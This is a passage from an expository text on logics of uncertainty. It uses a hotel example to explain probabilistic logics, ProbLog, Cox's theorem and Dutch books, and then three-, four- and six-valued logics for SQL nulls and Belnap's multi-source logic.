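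Adams improved on the rule that a conclusion's probability can't fall short of 1 by more than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Suppose the hotel is 0.9 sure that John is over 1.80 m, 0.8 sure that he weighs over 90 kg and 0.8 sure that he has a bad back. It concludes that he is over 1.80 m and either weighs over 90 kg or has a bad back. The shortfalls add up to 0.5, so the rule guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. But the conclusion still follows if either the premise about his weight or the one about his back is dropped, though not if both are. Adams therefore halves these two premises' shortfalls. The total falls to 0.3, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7.

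### Most birds fly, and Tweety probably does

"Most birds fly" is about a proportion, while "Tweety probably flies" is about a degree of belief. Joseph Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* represents the proportion with a probability distribution over the individuals in a world, and the degree of belief with a distribution over possible worlds. "Most birds fly" is therefore true or false in each world, depending on what proportion of its birds fly. Tweety also either flies or doesn't in each world, and the agent's degree of belief that Tweety flies is the total probability of the worlds in which Tweety does.

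Weights on worlds alone can't express the proportion of birds that fly. Giving "every bird flies" a probability of 0.9 fails because the statement is false in any world that contains a penguin. Once the system learns of one, the probability drops to 0, although most birds still fly. Giving each bird a probability of at least 0.9 of flying also fails, because the system may know that a particular penguin doesn't fly.

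Halpern shows that one logic can contain both kinds of probability, so it can express that an agent is 0.8 sure that more than 90% of birds fly. No proof system can derive every valid statement of the full logic, but Halpern gives complete systems for restricted versions.

Someone still has to decide how proportions should guide beliefs. The hotel did this when it gave "John is over 1.80 m" a probability of 0.5 because about half of comparable guests are that tall. If John is a professional basketball player, other basketball players are a better comparison. A high proportion among birds likewise puts no limit on the proportion among penguins. In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, Jim Baldwin concludes that a system must take all relevant information into account before applying a general figure to a particular case.

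### Building a distribution from small pieces

Twenty statements can produce 2²⁰ worlds, more than a million. Nilsson considered his full method impractical for even a dozen or so statements, and no expert could supply a weight for every world. Later formalisms calculate the weights from a much smaller set of numbers.

A Bayesian network, developed by Judea Pearl and others in the 1980s, is a diagram with an arrow from each statement to the ones it directly influences. The arrows must not form a loop. For each statement, the designer enters its probability under every combination of truth values of its direct influences. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the weight of a world. If none of the 20 statements has more than two direct influences, 80 numbers are enough, because the network assumes that once a statement's direct influences are known, the statements further upstream make no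 difference to its probability. Unlike a fixed formula for "and", a network lets the designer choose such assumptions separately for each connection.

Markov logic attaches weights to whole formulas, as Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2012) explain in *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted CNF's*. Each world's score starts at 1 and is multiplied by e to the power w for every instance of a formula with weight w that is true in that world. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the world's probability. Suppose the only formula is "if A then B" with a weight of 1.1, so the multiplier is about 3. The three worlds that satisfy the formula score about 3 each and the remaining world scores 1, so the formula has a probability of about 0.9. The world that violates the formula is less probable than each of the others but still possible.

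The weight is harder to interpret than a probability, because its effect depends on the other formulas. If the designer adds the formula A with the same weight, the scores of the four worlds become 9, 3, 3 and 3. The probability of "if A then B" falls to 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.83, although its own weight has not changed.

### A lawn in four worlds

ProbLog adds probabilities to logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules. Fierens and colleagues use this example, in which ":-" means "if":

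```
0.3::rain.
0.2::sprinkler.
wet :- rain.
wet :- sprinkler.
```

ProbLog treats the two facts with probabilities as independent. Each combination of including or leaving out these facts is called a total choice, and ProbLog applies the rules to every total choice.

| Facts included | Probability | Is the grass wet? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | No |
| Rain | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Yes |
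| Sprinkler | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Yes |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Yes |

The probability that the grass is wet is 0.24 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.44. If someone sees that it is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.30 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.68. If they then find the sprinkler on, which already explains the wet grass, the probability of rain falls back to 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.3, and the program needs no extra rule for this.

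ProbLog gives an exact figure where Nilsson's method would give a range, because it assumes that the basic facts are independent. Without that assumption, the probability of rain or sprinkler could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. ProbLog also makes the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program can't derive is false. In this program, a burst pipe can't make the grass wet unless the designer adds burst pipes, whereas the hotel's first knowledge base allowed John to need a long bed for a reason it didn't mention.

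Unlike Bayesian networks, ProbLog allows circular rules, such as "a person smokes if a friend of theirs smokes". Two friends can both count as smokers only if at least one of them smokes for a reason that doesn't depend on the other.

Circular rules that involve "not" can leave statements neither true nor false. Under the semantics ProbLog uses, the rules "Ann works if Ben doesn't" and "Ben works if Ann doesn't" leave both "Ann works" and "Ben works" unknown. Fierens and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring every total choice to make every statement either true or false, since otherwise the program wouldn't define a probability for each statement. *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026), which presents a more general language that includes ProbLog, describes the same restriction.

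### What exact answers cost

A program with 40 uncertain facts has more than a trillion total choices. *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* (2019) calls listing them infeasible and describes how ProbLog uses weighted model counting instead. ProbLog translates the program into a two-valued formula and gives a weight to each basic statement and to its negation. For each assignment that makes the formula true, it multiplies the weights, and then it adds up the products. In the lawn example, the formula requires the grass to be wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on. If someone observes that the grass is dry, only one assignment remains, with a weight of 0.56.

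Good solvers avoid checking every assignment by splitting the formula into parts that don't affect each other and reusing results. Fierens and colleagues also discard rules that have no bearing on the question. Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, and in the worst case all known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of statements. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is as hard as this counting, so even a network specified by only 80 numbers may require a very long calculation.

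A common alternative is to estimate the probability by sampling. A program can draw 10,000 random total choices for the lawn and count how often the grass is wet, which usually gives a result within 0.01 of 0.44. The estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on the number of facts. But hardly any samples will contain a one-in-a-million observation, so this method is poor at estimating probabilities given such an observation.

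### Bets that lose in every world

None of this explains why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability in the first place. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and de Finetti gave an answer in the 1920s and 1930s that is now called the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The argument has these premises:

- An agent's degree of belief in a statement is the price, in dollars, at which the agent is willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
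- An agent who would accept each of several trades would also accept them all together.
- It is irrational to accept trades that lose money in every possible world.

Suppose an agent believes A to degree 0.7 and "if A then B" to degree 0.9, but B only to degree 0.5, which is below Nilsson's lower bound of 0.6. An opponent sells the agent tickets on A and on the conditional for $1.60 in total and buys a ticket on B from the agent for $0.50, so the agent has spent $1.10 net. In world 3, where A is false and B is true, the agent collects a dollar on the conditional and pays out a dollar on B, for a net return of zero. In each of the other three worlds the agent gets back one dollar, so it loses at least ten cents whatever John's height is.

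De Finetti proved that an agent avoids all such losses exactly when the prices are probabilities. Half of the proof shows that probabilities prevent these losses. If the prices come from weights on worlds, each ticket costs what it pays on average, so every package of trades has an average gain of zero. A package that lost money in every world would have an average gain below zero.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. A cautious agent might pay at most $0.20 for a ticket on A but sell one only for $0.80 or more. It has no single price, yet it can't be forced into a sure loss. The last premise is demanding because the agent has to recognise which combinations of statements are impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, most formal models require rational agents to be logically omniscient, meaning that they see every consequence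 of every statement. For a large knowledge base, just checking that the prices are consistent may take too long.

The betting argument assumes two-valued truth because a ticket on a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A ticket on "John is tall" has no clear payout if he is 1.75 m. The players could agree that a ticket pays the statement's degree of truth in dollars. Suppose "John is tall" and "John is not tall" are each true to degree 0.5, and a statement joined by "and" takes the lower degree of its two parts. A ticket on "John is tall and not tall" would then pay $0.50, and an agent who priced it at $0.50 would lose nothing. The argument therefore requires a price of zero for a contradiction only if contradictions never pay.

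### Cox's theorem

Richard Cox, an American physicist, tried to reach the same conclusion in 1946 without any bets. Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* sets out what he assumed:

- The degree to which an agent believes a statement, given some information, is a real number. Any two beliefs are therefore comparable in strength.
- The degree of belief in "not V" depends only on the degree of belief in V, given the same information.
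- The degree of belief in "V and W" depends only on the degree of belief in V and on the degree of belief in W given V.
- The functions behind the last two premises are smooth. Cox required them to have second derivatives, while later versions mostly require the function for "and" to be continuous and strictly increasing.

By the theorem, the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities, perhaps on a different scale. For example, an agent who always reported the square of a probability would be consistent with this result, because taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

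The premise about "and" uses the belief in W given V, rather than the belief in W alone. It is therefore not truth-functional, and it is consistent with the earlier proof that no formula can calculate the probability of "V and W" from just the probabilities of V and W. Suppose A and "not A" each have degree 0.5. Given A, an agent is certain of A and rules out "not A", so "A and A" and "A and not A" get different values.

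The main step of the proof concerns three statements, such as "John is over 1.80 m", "he weighs over 90 kg" and "he will arrive by car". An agent can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Both ways produce the same conjunction, so they must give the same degree. This property is called associativity, and Cox showed that a smooth function with it must be multiplication on some scale. A similar argument about double negation shows that the function for "not" is 1 − x.

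In both arguments, equivalent statements count as the same statement, and *The Cox Theorem* points out that the usual setting for the theorem is a Boolean algebra. Every law of two-valued logic is therefore assumed before any numbers are assigned. The numbers in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) are degrees of belief that a proposition is true, although the text presents the theorem as proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic to "partial truths". The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject a degree of truth for "John is tall".

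Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, accept the premise about "and" but reject the premise that belief in A fixes belief in "not A". Someone who knows nothing naturally has little support for either A or "not A", and the rejected premise rules this out. They find it unsurprising that probability is the only system left after such a premise.

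The smoothness condition matters too. The minimum satisfies the requirement that both routes to a conjunction agree, and Halpern cites an example by Dubois and Prade in which degrees combined by the minimum meet the premises about "and" and "not" without being probabilities on any scale. Requiring a strictly increasing function excludes this example. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) presents the choice between product and minimum as the choice between probability and possibility theory, a rival way of grading belief. However, its axioms include Cox's premise about "not", which possibility theory violates. For example, someone who knows nothing about John's height regards "over 1.80 m" and its negation as both fully possible.

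### Halpern's twelve worlds

Even with smooth functions, Cox's premises don't guarantee that degrees of belief can be rescaled into probabilities. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructs an agent with twelve possible worlds who satisfies all the premises but whose degrees of belief can't be rescaled this way. The worlds come in four groups of three. The table gives their relative weights within each group and the agent's degrees of belief, where δ is a tiny positive number.

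| Weights | First world, given the first two | First two worlds, given all three | First world, given all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, the function for "and" must turn the first two degrees into the third. Multiplication does this in the first three rows and is slightly off in the last. The function can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Starting with the last two gives 5/19 by the second row, and combining 3/5 with 5/19 gives (3 − δ)/19 by the fourth. Starting with the first two gives 3/11 by the first row, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 by the third. The two results differ, which can't happen if the degrees are probabilities on some scale.

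The agent never encounters this disagreement, because it would arise only if a single chain of increasingly specific statements had the successive degrees 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, and these twelve worlds contain no such chain. Cox's argument proves that the routes agree for combinations of degrees that occur, but the theorem requires them to agree for all combinations.

Halpern discusses several repairs:

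- Jeff Paris, a British logician, assumes that for any three degrees some chain of statements comes as close to them as one likes. This rules out every finite set of worlds, and many applications in AI have finitely many.
- One can require the functions for "and" and "not" to behave well even for degrees that no statement has. This covers finite cases, but Halpern finds one of the necessary equations for "not" hard to justify.
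- One can add an endless series of coin tosses to the agent's worlds. The agent then needs beliefs about coins that have nothing to do with the problem.
- One can require the same functions to work across a large family of finite problems. Halpern considers this perhaps the most reasonable option.

Adding coins or further problems still rules out an agent with finitely many grades of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) avoids Paris's assumption and doesn't require degrees of plausibility to be numbers. It requires that a statement's plausibility stay the same under certain logically irrelevant changes, and that plausibility preserve the distinctions two-valued logic already makes. The degrees then correspond to fractions between 0 and 1 that behave as probabilities.

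Halpern doesn't think the counterexample is a reason to abandon probability. He points to other justifications for using it, and suspects that any agent who meets Cox's original premises has beliefs close to probabilities. The agent in his counterexample certainly has such beliefs, because δ is tiny.

### Is probability all that AI needs?

In the 1980s many AI researchers thought probability unsuitable for their systems. According to *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Parsons, 2009), the first conference on uncertainty in AI took place in 1985 because a group of researchers felt that their views on using probability weren't getting a fair hearing. Peter Cheeseman, one of the most outspoken advocates of probability, declared in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that the many alternative schemes were unnecessary because "probability is all that is needed". The British statistician Dennis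 Lindley argued in 1987 that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and is adequate for every problem involving it.

Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, included fuzzy methods in this verdict, claiming that they use the same representation as probability and make more assumptions where their calculations differ from those of probability. At the same conference, Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, asked how probability could represent "it is very likely that Mary is young", which combines a vague probability with a vague predicate.

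A defender of probability can answer at least half of this. Dubois and Prade quote Cheeseman's definition of vagueness as "uncertainty about meaning", which allows a probability distribution over possible cut-offs for "young". Suppose Mary is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40, and the cut-off is equally likely to be 25 or 35. She is young on both cut-offs if she is 20, on one if she is 30 and on neither if she is 40, so the probability that she is young is 0.5. The calculation works, but it treats the meaning of "young" as unknown, or at least as a choice among sharp meanings. Philosophers dispute whether that is the right account of vague words.

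Ignorance is a more serious problem for the claim, because probability is supposed to handle this kind of uncertainty. Dubois and Prade imagine someone who knows nothing about a horse race and gives 0.5 both to "horse 4 will win" and to "a horse with an even number will win". The first statement entails the second, so the probability that some other even-numbered horse will win is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and someone who knows nothing ends up nearly certain that horses 2 and 6 will lose. The usual reply is to count the horses first. With eight horses, the two statements get 1/8 and 1/2. Dubois and Prade answer that people who build knowledge bases often can't list all the alternatives in advance, and need to add new ones later without starting again.

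The same objection applies to the earlier pair of agents, who both gave a coin a 0.5 probability of heads, one after thousands of tosses and the other without ever seeing it, but only if each agent's belief is reduced to a single number for a single toss. A distribution over whole series of tosses distinguishes them. If the agent who has never seen the coin considers every possible bias equally likely, its probability for another head after ten heads in a row is 11/12, while the experienced agent's has barely moved.

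Spreading belief evenly over a coin's possible biases still does not distinguish ignorance from knowledge. An uninformed agent who does this has exactly the same beliefs as someone who knows that the coin came from a machine whose coins have evenly spread biases. Nilsson's solution is to store a lower and an upper probability. Someone with good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases stores 0.5 for both, and someone with no evidence stores 0 and 1.

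These intervals also have drawbacks. In *Responses*, John Lemmer expects belief functions, which are formally related to such intervals, to be harder to get from experts than probabilities, because they require more numbers with a less intuitive meaning. An agent can also start with too much ignorance. If it rules out no distribution over the coin's bias, its interval starts at 0 to 1 and never narrows, because even after ten heads some of those distributions still make tails almost certain.

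## Is "unknown" a third truth value?

Probabilities require figures that a hotel often doesn't have. When John's height field is blank, the hotel's database software stores a marker called a null instead of estimating his height, and it treats "John is over 1.80 m" as "unknown" rather than true or false. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin report in *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* (2019) that every database management system uses three truth values in this way. The rule is part of the standard for SQL, the language used to query such databases.

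By storing a null for John's height, the hotel avoids inventing a number. But John does have a height, so de Finetti's warning against treating doubt as a third answer applies to the null.

### Kleene's tables

The rules for calculating with "unknown" come from the American logician Stephen Kleene, whose third value covered statements that are undefined or too difficult to compute. Edgar Codd, the inventor of the relational database, proposed using them for missing data in 1975. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. For "and" and "or", the order of A and B makes no difference:

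| A | B | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| False | False | False | False |
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the hotel knows that John weighs 80 kg, "John is over 1.80 m and weighs over 90 kg" is false whatever his height, and the table gives false. If it knows that he weighs 95 kg, the result depends on his missing height, and the table gives unknown. If true, unknown and false are written as 1, 0.5 and 0, the table again follows Zadeh's formulas.

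The tables are useful for databases because filling in a blank can change an unknown result to true or false but can't change a result that was already true or false. Logicians express this by ordering the values by knowledge as well as by truth. In the knowledge ordering, unknown lies below both true and false, and neither true nor false lies above the other.

### John disappears from the guest list

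Suppose the hotel runs this query, in which "<>" means "is not equal to":

```
SELECT name FROM guests
WHERE height = 180 OR height <> 180
```

Every height satisfies the condition, so the query should return every guest. But for John, both comparisons are unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. SQL returns only rows for which the condition is true, so it leaves John out.

The standard in database theory is that a query should return its certain answers. These are the answers that are correct in every completion of the data, meaning every way of replacing the nulls with actual values. John is a certain answer to this query.

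SQL can also return too much. *Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics* (Console, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2016) gives an example that can be put in terms of hotel rooms. One table lists all the rooms, 101 and 102. Another lists the occupied rooms, and it contains 102 and an entry whose room number is missing. To find the vacant rooms, the hotel asks for everything in the first table except what is in the second. SQL returns 101, but the missing number might be 101, so that room may be occupied.

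The mistake arises because SQL uses "unknown" for only some basic statements. A comparison with a null is unknown, but "101 is in the list of occupied rooms" is false if the list has no entry reading "101", so its negation is true.

Certain answers avoid both errors, but they are hard to compute. With 20 missing room numbers in a hotel of 100 rooms, there are 100²⁰ ways to fill them in. For some queries, finding the certain answers is coNP-complete, so all known methods need exponential time in the worst case. By contrast, evaluating a query by Kleene's tables is in AC0, one of the lowest classes of computational difficulty.

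### An "unknown" with a guarantee

Libkin had already found a way to prevent the false answers, and the 2016 paper derives it from a general recipe. His procedure keeps Kleene's tables but evaluates basic statements differently:

- "Room 101 is in the list" is true if the list contains 101, false if no entry could turn out to be 101, and unknown otherwise.
- "x equals y" is true if x and y are the same entry, false if they are two different actual values, and unknown otherwise.

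Whatever this procedure labels true or false has that value in every completion. It now labels room 101 as unknown and room 102 as definitely not vacant. The procedure is still in AC0. It doesn't return John as an answer, though, because his two height comparisons are both still unknown.

Console and colleagues prove that no other three-valued procedure that builds up its result from basic statements can be more informative and still give the guarantee, so a better table would not bring John back. A program could first check whether a query's condition is true in every database, which would catch John's case. But no algorithm can decide this for all conditions in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" at the core of SQL.

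Two truth values cannot provide the guarantee either if the software evaluates "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. When the room number is missing, the software still has to label "room 101 is occupied" either true or false. If it picks true, it may be wrong, because the number might be 102. If it picks false, "not" makes "room 101 is not occupied" true, which may also be wrong.

A fourth value, "sometimes", adds information with little extra work. It marks statements that are true in some completions and false in others, and room 101 gets this value instead of "unknown". This value shows that further reasoning about the hotel's present data cannot settle whether the room is vacant. The information is lost when two such statements are combined. "A or B" can be true in every completion even though A and B are each true only in some, as happens when B is "not A". The table for "sometimes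 or sometimes" therefore has to give "unknown". The three-valued and four-valued procedures always agree on which statements are true and which are false.

### Six levels of partial knowledge

Computer scientists have proposed logics with three, four, five and seven values for missing data. Codd considered a fourth value in 1987 but decided against it because it added complexity. In their 2019 paper, Console and colleagues try to derive the right number of values instead of choosing it.

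They assume that an agent may know only partly which worlds make a statement true. The agent can ask whether some world makes a statement A true and whether some world makes A false. Each answer can be "yes", "no" or "not known", which gives nine combinations. Three are ruled out because A must be true or false in each world. For instance, if no world makes A true, the agent can infer that A is false in all of them. The remaining six combinations are the truth values of the new logic. The last two columns show what the logic's truth tables give when a statement is combined with itself.

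| Value of A | True in some world? | False in some world? | "A and A" | "A or A" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | Yes | No | Always true | Always true |
| Always false | No | Yes | Always false | Always false |
| Sometimes true and sometimes false | Yes | Yes | Sometimes false | Sometimes true |
| Sometimes true | Yes | Not known | Unknown | Sometimes true |
| Sometimes false | Not known | Yes | Sometimes false | Unknown |
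| Unknown | Not known | Not known | Unknown | Unknown |

The third row shows how the tables work. Suppose A and B are each true in some worlds and false in others. "A and B" is then sometimes false, because it is false wherever A is false. Whether it is ever true depends on whether A and B are true in the same world, which can't be determined from their two values. The table therefore has to give "sometimes false", even when B is A itself.

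Database software speeds up queries by deleting repeated conditions, which relies on idempotence, and rearranging the rest, which relies on the distributive law. Only "always true", "always false" and "unknown" keep their value in both of the last two columns. The rules for these three values are exactly Kleene's, which also satisfy the distributive law. Kleene's logic is therefore the largest part of the six-valued logic that contains "always true" and obeys both laws.

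This result justifies the SQL committee's choice, but only given its priorities. The three discarded values carry information about the data, but SQL omits them because they would interfere with standard optimisation methods.

### The same queries with two truth values

The 2019 paper then proves that neither "unknown" nor any of the other extra truth values lets first-order queries over databases with nulls express anything new.

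The proof replaces each many-valued condition by several two-valued ones, one for each truth value. For SQL's version of "height = 180", they are:

- True: the height is not null, and it is 180.
- False: the height is not null, and it is something other than 180.
- Unknown: the height is null.

These conditions treat a null as an entry that a field either contains or doesn't. Compound conditions follow from the tables. "A or B" is true if the "true" condition for either A or B holds, and false if the "false" conditions for both hold. The query that left out John becomes "return every guest whose height is not null", which gives the same result without a third truth value.

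A statement with "some" or "every" combines as many truth values as there are guests. The theorem therefore requires that "A and A and A" always has the same value as "A and A", and likewise for "or". The statement's value then depends only on whether each truth value occurs never, once or more than once among the guests, which two-valued first-order logic can express. Kleene's logic and the six-valued logic both meet the requirement. Łukasiewicz's "and" with five evenly spaced degrees of truth doesn't, because if A is 0.75, "A and A" is 0.5 and "A and A and A" is 0.25. The theorem is about missing data and doesn't show that degrees of truth are unnecessary.

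This is consistent with the 2016 theorem that two-valued evaluation can't give the guarantee, because that theorem is about software that takes a query as written and turns false into true at each "not". The translation never does this. It has separate conditions for "room 101 is occupied" being true and being false, and neither is the negation of the other. Under Libkin's rules, the statement is true if the list contains 101, and false if every entry in the list is an actual number other than 101. If the list contains 102 and a null, neither condition holds, and this represents "unknown".

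The translation reproduces the rules it starts from, including any errors. Translating SQL's own rules still gives a query that reports room 101 as vacant, and Libkin's guarantee still holds when his rules are translated. A person or program has to rewrite each query before it runs, and the designer has to decide whether that is less trouble than a third truth value.

Console and colleagues ask whether databases should now abandon many-valued logic, and answer "Most likely not". The rewritten queries are no harder in theory, but they may run more slowly in practice because 40 years of work on query optimisation was based on three truth values. Console and colleagues do think designers of new query languages could use only two. Hugh Darwen and Chris Date had gone further in 1995 and suggested getting rid of nulls.

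### "Known A", "known not A" or neither

Dubois's more basic objection to the third value is that true and false are properties a statement has in a world, while "unknown" describes an agent's information about the statement. He considers the number of truth values a matter of convention, unlike a lack of information.

He shows how the confusion arises in the mathematics. If an agent knows that A is true, the set of values A might have is {1}. If the agent knows that A is false, the set is {0}, and if the agent doesn't know, it is {0, 1}. "Unknown" is therefore a set of truth values, not a third truth value. Applying the two-valued table for "or" to every pair of values from two such sets gives exactly Kleene's results. For example, {0, 1} combined with {0, 1} gives {0, 1}.

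But this calculation includes pairs that can't occur. If A has the value 1, "not A" has the value 0, so only two of the four pairs are possible, and "A or not A" is true in both. Calculating with ranges of numbers can cause the same kind of error. If x is known only to lie between 0 and 1, subtracting that range from itself puts x − x anywhere between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. When the basic statements in a formula are unrelated and each occurs only once, every pair is possible and Kleene's result is exact. John's query doesn't meet this condition, because the same missing height occurs in it twice.

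The mistake of treating "unknown" as a truth value is easy to overlook because the middle value can also mean "borderline". In *Borderline vs. Unknown*, Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry attribute much of the confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty to the formal similarity between three-valued treatments of vagueness and of missing information. A middle value is at least defensible for "John is tall or not tall", though supervaluationists would disagree. It is not defensible for "John is over 1.80 m or not", which is true whatever John's height is.

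Epistemic logic, a branch of modal logic, keeps truth two-valued and expresses ignorance in the statement itself. It adds an operator, written as a box, that can be read as "it is known that".

 

An accessibility relation gives the operator its meaning. A world is accessible from another if an agent in the second can't rule out being in the first. "Known A" is true in a world if A is true in every world accessible from that world.

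With John's height field blank, the hotel can't exclude worlds in which he is over 1.80 m or worlds in which he isn't. It is therefore false that the hotel knows he is over 1.80 m, and also false that it knows he is not. It is true that the hotel knows he either is or is not over 1.80 m. There are still three possible situations (A is known, not A is known, or neither is known), but every statement about them is either true or false. The operator "known" isn't truth-functional, because one true statement can be known while another is not. For example, John may be over 1.80 m and have a bad back, while the hotel knows only about his back.

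Different accessibility relations suit different kinds of information. In S5, the system logicians use for knowledge, the relation divides the worlds into groups, and the agent can't tell apart the worlds within a group. Every world is accessible from itself, so whatever the agent knows is true. KD45, the system for belief, requires only that each world has at least one world accessible from it, along with two conditions that give agents correct beliefs about their own beliefs. An agent can therefore be wrong about John but can't believe a contradiction.

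Dubois finds the accessibility relation unclear as a description of incomplete information, and offers a smaller logic called MEL that does without it. MEL uses only the set of worlds that the agent can't exclude, and "known A" is true if A holds in all of them. The operator applies only to ordinary two-valued statements, so MEL can't express "it is known that A is known". It can express two distinctions that an ordinary knowledge base can't:

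- "Not known A" differs from "known not A". A two-valued knowledge base can contain only "not A".
- "Known A or known B" differs from "known (A or B)". If John and Karl share a key, the hotel may know that one of them has it without knowing which.

If we put "known" in front of every statement in a two-valued knowledge base, the new knowledge base entails "known *p*" in MEL exactly when the original entails *p*. Certain answers fit the same pattern, since they are the answers that hold in every world the data allow. The modal approach therefore doesn't remove the computation needed to find them.

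### A computer with several informants

The hotel may have conflicting information as well as missing information, because John's passport and his medical file may contradict each other. In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap described a computer that receives reports from several informants and never deletes a report. *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) sets out his scheme, which builds on work by Michael Dunn. For each basic statement, the computer records one of four values: told true, told false, told neither or told both.

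These values amount to two yes-or-no entries, one for whether any informant has asserted the statement and one for whether any has denied it. The computer counts "A and B" as asserted if it has an assertion of A and one of B, and as denied if it has a denial of either. That produces this table for "and":

| A and B | B: told true | B: told neither | B: told both | B: told false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
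| **A: told true** | Told true | Told neither | Told both | Told false |
| **A: told neither** | Told neither | Told neither | Told false | Told false |
| **A: told both** | Told both | Told false | Told both | Told false |
| **A: told false** | Told false | Told false | Told false | Told false |

"Not" swaps "told true" and "told false" and leaves the other two values unchanged. "Or" works like "and" with the roles of assertion and denial exchanged. Removing "told both" gives Kleene's tables, and removing "told neither" instead gives the tables of the Logic of Paradox, in which the philosopher Graham Priest allows some sentences to be both true and false.

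In Belnap's logic, a conclusion follows if it is told true or told both whenever each of the premises is. "John is over 1.80 m and he is not" is told both, but nobody has said anything about whether he arrives by car, so the contradiction doesn't entail that he does. In a two-valued knowledge base, it would entail every statement.

Belnap's logic keeps a contradiction from entailing everything, but modus ponens fails in it. Suppose a system has been told that A is both true and false, and that B is only false. "If A then B", read as "not A or B", then also comes out both true and false. Both premises count as asserted because each is at least true, but B does not. Ciucci and Dubois point out that adding the resolution rule to Belnap's logic restores the inference, but the result is Kleene's logic, in which a contradiction again entails everything.

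Belnap's tables have the same trouble with related statements as Kleene's. The entry for "told both and told neither" looks odd, but Dubois explains how it could arise. One informant says that John is over 1.80 m, another denies it, and neither mentions a car. The second would deny that John is over 1.80 m and arrives by car, and the first has no opinion on it, so "told false" is reasonable. By the same table, however, the computer has to give "told false" to each of these:

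- John is over 1.80 m and arrives by car.
- John is over 1.80 m and doesn't arrive by car.
- John is not over 1.80 m and arrives by car.
- John is not over 1.80 m and doesn't arrive by car.

One of the four must be true, yet joining them with "or" gives "told false" again.

The tables can also attribute to the informants a claim that none of them made. Ciucci and Dubois give an example with three sources, which might be people describing John. A travel agent says that John doesn't weigh over 90 kg, and that he is over 1.80 m or has a bad back. A doctor says that he is not over 1.80 m, and that he weighs over 90 kg if and only if he has a bad back. His brother says that he is over 1.80 m and weighs over 90 kg. The doctor's and the brother's reports both rule out the claim that John is over 1.80 m but not over 90 kg, and the agent's leaves it open, so the right verdict is "told false". Belnap's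 computer arrives at "told both", because it combines the brother's report about height with the agent's report about weight. It also cannot store the agent's statement that John is over 1.80 m or has a bad back, since it accepts reports only about basic statements.

### Three-valued logic inside modal logic

Translating the tables into modal logic shows exactly what they leave out. Ciucci and Dubois had translated Kleene's logic into MEL in earlier work. If a statement A is true, it becomes "known A"; if false, "known not A"; and if unknown, "neither known A nor known not A". A conclusion follows from its premises in Kleene's logic exactly when its translation follows from theirs in MEL.

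In Kleene's logic, "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true, so it translates to "known A or known B", not "known (A or B)". SQL's condition for the guest list therefore means "the height is known to be 180 cm, or known to be something else", which is false of John. SQL's answer to that question is correct, but the hotel meant to ask whether it is known that the height is either 180 cm or something else.

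These translations put "known" only directly before a basic statement or its negation. A three-valued logic can represent what an agent knows about each basic statement separately, but it can't represent that the agent knows John or Karl has the key without knowing which of them has it.

For Belnap's logic, the operator means "at least one source asserts". Told true becomes "some source asserts A and none asserts not A", and the other values follow the same pattern. Ordinary epistemic logic is unsuitable here because it allows the inference from "known A" and "known B" to "known (A and B)". With several sources, one may assert A and another B while none asserts both. The target logic, which the two researchers call BC, drops that inference. It can represent the doctor's full report, and it correctly gives "told false" for the claim that John is over 1.80 m but not over 90 kg.

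A middle value that stands for conflict has the same truth tables as one that stands for ignorance. Ciucci and Dubois, in *From paraconsistent three-valued logics to multiple-source epistemic logic*, interpret Priest's third value as a disagreement between two fully informed sources. They find that swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout turns their modal translation into the one for missing information. The modal formulas therefore distinguish a blank field from two contradictory documents, but a hotel that stores only the middle value can't tell which it has.

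### Why keep the tables?

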